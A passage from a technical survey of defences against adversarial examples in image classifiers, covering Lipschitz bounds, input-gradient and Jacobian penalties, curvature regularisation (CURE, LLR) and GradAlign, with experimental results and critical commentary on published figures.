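The product bound is always valid, but it may be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ten such pairs, the bound exceeds one million and the true constant is still 1.

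Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most, after passing through the activation functions, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend to be misaligned. In an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant singular value and random directions, each activation layer makes the bound too large by a factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its bound would be nearly 100 times too large. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant instead is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

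Orthogonal matrices remove this source of error. A square orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally, so successive layers cannot be misaligned. Without activation functions, a stack of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the bound. Any remaining looseness comes from ReLUs switching off units and rectangular matrices discarding some directions.

Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales signals to a standard spread, can undo the benefit of shrinking a weight matrix by scaling the signal back up. At test time it multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which must be included in the product along with the spectral norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that this cancellation can occur when training constrains only the weight matrices.

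In a small convolutional network trained without any such control, they found that the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. The median certified radius was 0.012, while their attacks needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times as large. They then trained the same architecture with the certificate built into the loss, adding √2·c·L to every wrong class's score, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. With this addition, the network classifies a training picture correctly only if its margin exceeds √2·c·L. The bound fell to 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation that had fooled the original network.

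## Experiments that penalise the size of the input gradient

A gradient-norm penalty is awkward to train with because it adds the size of the input gradient, which is already a derivative, to the loss. Each weight update differentiates the loss, so training requires second derivatives. For years, networks trained this way were clearly less robust than adversarially trained ones. In 2024, an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, narrowed the gap to a few percentage points. Its results suggest that much of the earlier weakness came from the networks' activation functions.

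### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun penalised the rate at which a squared-error loss changes with the input. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez carried the idea over to the cross-entropy loss. Each training step has four stages:

1. Run the picture forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the picture with the chain rule, layer by layer. This gives the input gradient g.
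3. Add the penalty λ‖g‖² to the loss.
4. Work backwards from this total to the weights. Because g also depends on the weights, this pass has to retrace the calculations of stage 2.

The method is called double backpropagation because it needs a second backward pass. The penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is 2λ times the product of g and a matrix of mixed second derivatives, each taken once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to a weight. For a large image classifier this matrix would have trillions of entries, but software can compute the product without building it.

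In the two-pixel classifier, with weights (3, −4), the squared gradient norm at the picture (0.6, 0.3) was 2.75. Its derivative with respect to the weights is (−1.55, −1.98), so the penalty moves the weights along (1.55, 1.98). This direction is the sum of (−0.66, 0.88), which shrinks both weights towards zero, and (2.21, 1.10), which raises the picture's score and so flattens the loss there. The second part is more than twice as long, so the penalty acts here mainly by making the classifier more confident, which can leave the boundary as steep as before.

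### The finite-difference version

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivatives by estimating the slope from two values of the loss. They compute the input gradient, divide it by its length to get a direction d, and take a small step h along it. The penalty is then

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

During the weight update, d is held constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Finlay and Oberman report a speed gain over double backpropagation of about 10% on networks for MNIST and about 50% on networks for CIFAR-10. To penalise the ℓ1 norm, they replace d with the signs of the gradient's entries, divided by √N. If N is the number of input values, this estimates the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N, so a given λ produces a much weaker penalty than it would with the exact norm.

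The finite-difference estimate differs from the true slope when the loss curves. For the two-pixel classifier, the true slope is 2.75. A step of 0.01, the length Finlay and Oberman used, gives 2.85, and a step of 0.12 gives 4.04. The excess grows with upward curvature, so the finite-difference penalty also discourages the loss from bending upwards along the gradient. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage because their safety bound requires a small first-order error as well as a small gradient.

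### Loss gradients and Jacobians

Some researchers penalise the Jacobian, the slopes of all the network's scores, instead of the slope of the loss. With cross-entropy, the two are linked by

∇ₓℓ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇zₖ,

where zₖ is the score for class k, pₖ is the probability the network gives to that class, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, so the loss gradient is small however steep the scores are. The Jacobian penalty has no such factor. Multiplying all scores by 10 made the loss gradient of the confident linear classifier about 590 times smaller, but it makes the squared Jacobian norm 100 times larger.

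Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. They prove that, to first order, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer is at least

(correct score − highest other score) / (√2 · ‖J(x)‖_F).

This has the same form as Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin certificate, but it uses the slope at one image instead of an upper bound on the slope everywhere. It is therefore an approximation and does not certify robustness.

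The Jacobian penalty also penalises some harmless changes in the scores. If a change to the picture raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, but the Jacobian is larger. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, an earlier proposal, avoids this by penalising the difference between the gradients of each pair of scores. With 100 classes, it covers 4,950 pairs, while the Jacobian penalty covers 100 gradients.

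### Early experiments on small pictures

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and two similar datasets, one of house numbers and one of letters. They compared the gradient-norm penalty with defensive distillation and adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. For each dataset, they chose the λ that did best against FGSM examples made on other networks, provided the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on clean images. They then attacked every network with FGSM examples made for it and for each of the others.

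The penalised networks were the most robust to examples made for other networks when the perturbation budget was large. At budgets up to 0.3, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better. But examples made for the penalised networks fooled those networks and all the others about equally well. The evidence for robustness therefore mostly concerns black-box attackers who use a different kind of network. An attacker who trained a penalised network could have beaten every defence in the comparison.

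The distilled networks clearly showed gradient masking. On two of the three datasets, their gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM returned the original image, but perturbations computed on another network fooled them easily.

Accuracy became a poor measure for attacks without a tight limit on how much they could change the image, because an answer counted as wrong may not have been a mistake. One attack kept changing the most influential pixels until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. When Ross and Doshi-Velez ran it on the penalised networks, many of the altered digits looked like the chosen digit, and a small study with 11 people supported this impression.

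Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained networks normally, then added the Jacobian penalty in a second phase, which reduced accuracy less than using it from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The table shows the average norm of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's norm.

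| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.0% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the size of the perturbation that DeepFool needed, and accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. The comparison with adversarial training means little, though, because that baseline barely improved on no defence. It used the early method of mixing perturbed pictures into the training data, whereas Mądry and colleagues had already shown that training on PGD attacks gives far more robustness. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and a pixel-by-pixel attack, but not PGD in their main experiments. DeepFool finds one perturbation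 that works, but a better attack might find a smaller one.

Measurements on MNIST also show the limits of a penalty that acts only at the training images. With the Jacobian penalty, the average Jacobian norm rose from 0.032 on clean images to 0.055 on images altered by DeepFool. With adversarial training, the norm was higher, at 0.14, but almost the same on clean and altered images.

*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines the Jacobian penalty with a loss-gradient penalty in a method called J-SIGR. The loss-gradient penalty applies only to pixels that score below a threshold on a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel matters to the network's answer. The network can therefore stay sensitive to the object while becoming less sensitive to the background.

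Liu and colleagues report 57.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 46.1% for PGD adversarial training. This figure is doubtful. Elsewhere they give the same network's accuracy as 57.6% under FGSM and 53.7% under PGD, and a caption indicates that the network also had adversarial training. They found that accuracy stopped falling once the budget reached 0.5, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so any accuracy above chance there would mean that the attack was failing. They did not run AutoAttack.

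### Finlay and Oberman's tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman used much stronger tests. They attacked 1,000 pictures per dataset with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack and the LogBarrier attack, which does not rely on local slopes alone, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. PGD won on most pictures, but one of the others won on a significant share. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 were:

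| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly works, but adversarial training at 2/255 beat both penalised networks in all three accuracy columns. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points, which is the gap between the stronger penalty and adversarial training at 2/255. The gap at 8/255 is 12.7 points when the comparison is with the network adversarially trained for the larger budget. However, training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training.

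The saving made training on ImageNet practical. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They measured accuracy as how often the right class was among the network's top five. At a budget of 2/255, the stronger penalty raised accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, accuracy was still only 4.1%. This network used the squared ℓ2 penalty, which does not match ℓ∞ attacks, and they could not compare it with an adversarially trained ImageNet network because training one took too long.

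They checked for gradient masking in several ways besides the gradient-free attack. On CIFAR-10, the stronger ℓ2 penalty cut the average gradient norm from 3.05 to 0.35. The estimated first-order error for perturbations up to 0.5 fell from 1.80 to 0.02, so the loss was flatter around the images as well as at them. They also applied randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority answer. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, the certified error was 47% for the penalised network and 90% for the ordinary one. Gradient masking cannot make certified results look better than they are, but these results cover the vote over noisy copies, not the network's answer on a single image.

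### A transformer trained only on clean photographs

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, brought the penalty close to adversarial training on ImageNet. They used a Swin transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, and started from a network that others had already trained normally. They then trained it for 100 passes through the data with the loss

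0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the worst loss that an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can cause. The network never trained on an attacked picture.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared it under AutoAttack with a network trained on three-step PGD attacks, using the leading recipe for ImageNet and the same starting point:

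| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At the standard budget of 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch. An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The three PGD steps in adversarial training add six passes, for a total of eight, while the penalty needs five in total with double backpropagation. The accuracy gap is smaller at lower budgets, but the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255, and training for a smaller budget might have widened the gap.

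The gradient and curvature of the loss help to explain the remaining gap. On clean pictures, the two robust networks were almost identical in both respects. Each had an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, and the average spectral norm of the Hessian was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from a clean picture towards an attacked one, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network, a possibility the first-order bound allows for. They suggest that this network had overfitted to the clean pictures.

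The researchers also trained a Swin transformer on FGSM examples, which to first order is equivalent to using the ℓ1 penalty. Its robustness collapsed partway through training, while the penalised network's did not. By the 57th epoch, the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under 100-step PGD. FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of one large step, so a network can learn a loss that is low there and high elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

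The researchers checked thoroughly for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more images, and adding further attacks fooled it on 0.08% more. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% on examples made on the penalised network itself. If its own gradients had been useless to an attacker, the examples from the other network should have worked better. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

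Raising the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the weight on the ordinary loss to match, increased accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, a smaller convolutional network reached a robust accuracy of 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%.

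All these results come from one research group. Searches of the arXiv preprint server by topic and by title found no independent replication from 2025 or 2026.

### Why smooth activation functions matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the role of the activation function on a ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU units, which have a similar shape but bend gradually instead of at a sharp corner. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it briefly, and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained a copy of each network with the penalty and another with adversarial training, keeping the rest of the recipe the same. Accuracy on ImageNet was:

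| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only 1 point with adversarial training, because the two methods use different derivatives. Adversarial training uses the first derivative of each unit, which a ReLU has everywhere except at its corner. Double backpropagation also uses the second derivative, which for a ReLU is zero almost everywhere.

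For example, a single unit with input x = 1 might compute z = 2x + b with b = −1.9, so that z = 0.1. With a ReLU, the unit's output has a slope of 2 with respect to x, so the squared slope is 4. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and cut the squared slope to zero. But the derivative of the squared slope with respect to b is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. With a SiLU, the squared slope is 1.21 and its derivative with respect to b is about 2.2, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering b in small steps.

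The penalty still provides some training signal in a ReLU network, through the sizes of the weights and the curvature of the loss function. But as the weights change, units switch on and off, and the penalty jumps in ways that its derivative does not predict. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that gradient descent is therefore not guaranteed to lower the penalty.

The ablation used only one penalty strength, so it does not prove that gradient penalties always fail with ReLU. That strength was evidently too high for the ReLU network, since even clean accuracy fell to 17%. Finlay and Oberman had obtained real gains with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their finite-difference method may have helped, because a step of length h can cross a corner and capture the change in slope beyond it. Neither study tested this explanation.

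The optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into weight changes, mattered too. An ordinary Swin transformer has an average ℓ1 gradient norm of about 3,900, and a robust one has a norm of about 40, so the penalty shrinks greatly early in training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its derivatives. They started with a very low learning rate, which sets the overall step size, and phased the penalty in over the first five passes through the data. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, performance collapsed even on smooth networks. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear how much the optimiser contributed to the success.

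Robustness can suffer when an activation function is too smooth. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks with a family of activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this maximum was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side. For the standard SiLU it is only 0.5, so by this measure SiLU is smoother than ideal. However, Yu and colleagues studied adversarial training and trained only one network for each setting. The best value for a gradient penalty could be quite different, because double backpropagation uses the second derivative directly.

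### Constraining the gradient's direction

The input gradients of robust networks are smaller and also look different. In an ordinary Swin transformer, the gradient is strongest in flat areas of the image, and its strength has a correlation of about −0.44 with edge strength. In both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks, the correlation is about +0.57. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to have this pattern, to test whether it is only a by-product of robustness.

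They replaced the gradient-norm penalty with a penalty on the angle between the gradient of a class score with respect to the picture and a map of the picture's edges. The network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about three-fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They conclude that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. The result shows that training for edge alignment can produce robustness, but the gradients may also have become shorter during training, even though the penalty ignores their length.

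The method was also fragile. When the researchers aligned the gradient of the loss with the edges, training made no progress. When they aligned only the absolute values of the class gradient, the network learned a shortcut in which the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The gradients then matched the edges well, but the network was not robust.

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) aligns the loss gradient with the input image, and does the same for the activations of the first few layers. If the gradient points exactly along the image x, a small perturbation perpendicular to x has no first-order effect on the loss. Only changes along x have a first-order effect, and these mostly strengthen or weaken features already in the image. The argument does not limit the gradient's length or the curvature of the loss. It also applies only weakly to new images, because the alignment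 fell from about 0.93 on training images to 0.54 on test images, where 1 means parallel. At 0.54, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image is still 84% as long as the whole gradient.

The results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 74.6% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 0.1% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
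| The same, aimed at specific wrong classes | 0.0% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 57.3% |

DeepDefense was far more accurate than adversarial training under plain PGD, but less accurate once the attack aimed at specific wrong classes. An attack that is weak against one defence can be strong against another, so only a network's lowest accuracy across attacks is a good measure of its robustness. Across all 14 attacks in the full comparison, leaving out AutoAttack, the lowest accuracies were 19.4% for DeepDefense and 21.6% for adversarial training. DeepDefense's drop from 74.6% to 19.4% between two gradient-based attacks is a typical sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues report about 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for both DeepDefense and the undefended network. That figure cannot be right, because AutoAttack includes the attack with automatic step sizes, which alone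 cut the undefended network's accuracy to 0.1%.

### Penalties and smoother activations for stable explanations

Input gradients also serve as explanations, because they indicate which pixels most influenced an answer. An attacker may try to change the explanation without changing the answer. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour compared ways to prevent this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One was the gradient-norm penalty, written as a penalty on the squared gradient of the correct class's log-probability. Another replaced ReLU with a smoother function before training. They measured how far an attack could turn the gradient's direction, on a scale from 0 to about 2, where lower is better.

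| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activations | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Smoother activations stabilised the explanations about as well as the penalty did, but they lowered accuracy. The penalty gave the highest accuracy of any method in the study, but it required about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer a higher learning rate, which did nearly as well with no extra computation. They theorise that large steps steer training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights, and that this also limits curvature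 with respect to the input.

These figures measure how stable the explanations are, not the answers. A network whose gradient always points the same way can still be easy to fool if the gradient is large. The extreme case in the study was a ResNet-50 with activations smoothed only after training. Its sensitivity was 0.00, but its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

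## Experiments that penalise change in the gradient

The gradient-difference penalty began as an imitation of a side effect of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They then estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 test images and found that the largest had shrunk sharply, so the loss around each image was much closer to linear. The same extra training raised the alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature from 0.43 to 0.90.

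When the loss is nearly linear, a one-step attack works almost as well as one with many steps. At a budget of 4/255, where PGD had cut the ordinary network's accuracy to almost zero, the retrained network kept 61.0% accuracy against FGSM and 56.9% against 20-step PGD. But the drop in curvature might have been a by-product of whatever made the network robust, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty, CURE (curvature regularisation), that lowers curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples.

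### How CURE works

CURE starts from a network that has already finished ordinary training. For each picture x:

1. Compute the input gradient and keep only its signs, which give the direction of an FGSM attack.
2. Divide this list of signs by its Euclidean length to get z, a direction of length one. For a CIFAR-10 picture, every entry of z is 0.018 or −0.018.
3. Step to x + hz and compute the input gradient there.
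4. Add λ‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖² to the ordinary loss at x, and update the weights by double backpropagation.

The difference between the two gradients is about h times Hz, the rate at which the gradient changes along z. The penalty is therefore about h²‖Hz‖², and λ absorbs the factor h². In the two-pixel classifier, the exact length of Hz is 5.49. The gradients at the original picture and at the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.12 differ by 1.02 over a step of length 0.17, which gives an estimate of 5.98 for that length. The approximation avoids building the Hessian, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 picture.

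In a ReLU network, the step size h has to be large enough for the step to cross boundaries between linear regions. A tiny step would usually detect only the curvature that the logarithmic loss adds.

The method checks only one direction, z, per image. Earlier studies had found high curvature along the gradient, and the alignment of 0.43 supports this choice of direction. Using the gradient itself for z gave almost the same results as using its signs, but the signs suit ℓ∞ attacks better.

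The point x + hz lies in an attack direction, but it is not a full adversarial example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues settled on an ℓ2 step length of h = 1.5. They describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would move each value by less than a thirtieth of one level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would move each value by 6.9 of the 255 levels, just short of the usual budget of 8. The 0-to-1 scale is more plausible, because the much smaller step on the other scale would cross few creases. On either scale, CURE only compares the gradients at x and x + hz, and does not train the network to label x + hz correctly.

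### What CURE achieved

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned each network for 20 epochs with Adam, an adaptive optimiser. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. The penalty weight was 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for a wide ResNet, which has more channels in each layer. They tested with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD | Wide ResNet, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | Wide ResNet, clean |
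|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" describes CURE as comparable to adversarial training, though it is 7.4 points behind in the smaller network and 4.4 in the larger one. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the networks also differed in how they were trained. CURE needs much less computation, because the penalty takes two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and fine-tuning is short.

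The experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, used a larger budget of 12/255 and a ten-step attack. Accuracy under attack was 0.9% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 28.4% with CURE. The comparison figure for adversarial training, 33%, comes from another paper.

To check for gradient masking, they attacked the wide ResNet with PGD, and its accuracy fell only from 41.4% with 40 steps to 41.1% with 100. They also used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients because it estimates slopes from values of the loss at nearby points. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have beaten PGD, but the network kept 44.5% accuracy against it. On a batch of 1,000 pictures the two attacks reached similar losses, although SPSA did better on a few.

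During fine-tuning, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose, both along z and across 100 random directions that the penalty does not target. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarially trained networks. The experiment supports this but does not fully isolate curvature, because a network can also reduce the difference between two gradients by shortening both. CURE may therefore work partly as a gradient-norm penalty.

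### Penalising the gap between the loss and a straight line

CURE compares slopes at two points. Local linearity regularisation, or LLR, compares values of the loss with the values that the slope at the picture predicts. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the gap as

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ₓℓ(x)|.

This is the first-order error from the bounds above, measured at each training picture. By the triangle inequality, an attack δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ₓℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x), where the first term is the change that the slope predicts. LLR penalises both terms:

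ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ₓℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest gap.

The search for δ* starts from a random perturbation and takes gradient steps, as PGD does, but the steps widen the gap rather than raise the loss. Because the method assumes a smooth loss, Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth version of it, softplus, log(1 + eˣ).

The idea of measuring this gap came from studying adversarial training with too few PGD steps. With one or two steps, the gap was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, the gap was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training with a short attack evidently let the network distort its loss surface so that this attack missed the adversarial examples.

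LLR directly targets this twisting. With two search steps and no slope term, it reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. With one step, LLR also failed, reaching 1.6%.

For their main comparison, Qin and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with softplus units by four methods. One was TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's probabilities on clean and attacked pictures. The untargeted attack pushes towards the strongest wrong class, while the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was:

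| Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training led under the untargeted attack but dropped 5 points under the multi-targeted one. LLR dropped only 2, as expected if its loss is closer to linear, which would make weak attacks nearly as effective as strong ones. However, LLR used ten search steps here, so it probably saved little or no time.

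The same comparison strengthens the case for CURE. The published CURE network kept 37.57% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 45.43% for the version Qin and colleagues retrained. They credit most of the improvement in their retrained baselines to a better learning-rate schedule. Softplus may have helped too, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that smooth units matter greatly for double backpropagation. Because the schedule and the activation function changed together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

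On ImageNet, two search steps were enough for LLR, and training a ResNet-152 on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours, against 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training. On the first 1,000 test pictures, at a budget of 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, against 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR was also more accurate on clean pictures, at 72.7% against 69.2%. Qin and colleagues did not run the multi-targeted attack on ImageNet, because looping over 1,000 classes would have taken days. At 16/255, LLR's robust accuracy was 6.1%, about the same as for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

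Penalising the gap alone also limits the slope to some extent. For the cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues prove that the predicted change |δ·∇ₓℓ(x)| is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct class. In the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.12, γ is 0.084 and p is 0.67, so the bound is 0.50, and the actual value is 0.28. Removing the explicit slope term still lowered robust accuracy, from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

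### Why single-step training collapses

Adversarial training with FGSM needs only one attack step, but it often fails suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such failure in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network became robust only to the attack it trained on, with accuracy rising from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM but falling from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD.

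They traced this to the direction of the input gradient. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the budget. They therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

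A popular remedy was to start each attack from a random point, which its inventors thought helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing every perturbation in ten-step PGD training to change each pixel value by exactly ε. This made the attacks less varied, but robust accuracy barely changed, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%.

They argue instead that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter. At 8/255, the average perturbation has about the same ℓ2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step reached 45.35%, almost matching the 45.60% with random starts. Curvature affects a shorter step less, but training with random starts still failed at larger perturbation sizes, working up to 9/255 and collapsing to 0% at 10/255.

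Even a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters can collapse. In one such network, a filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Small random changes then switched many of its ReLU units on, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse, so they looked for a general penalty.

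### GradAlign

GradAlign adds to FGSM training the term

λ(1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η))),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The term is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained each network five times and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten starting points. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
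|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, and also in tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Networks trained with it kept 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, so the robustness is real, though smaller than PGD indicates.

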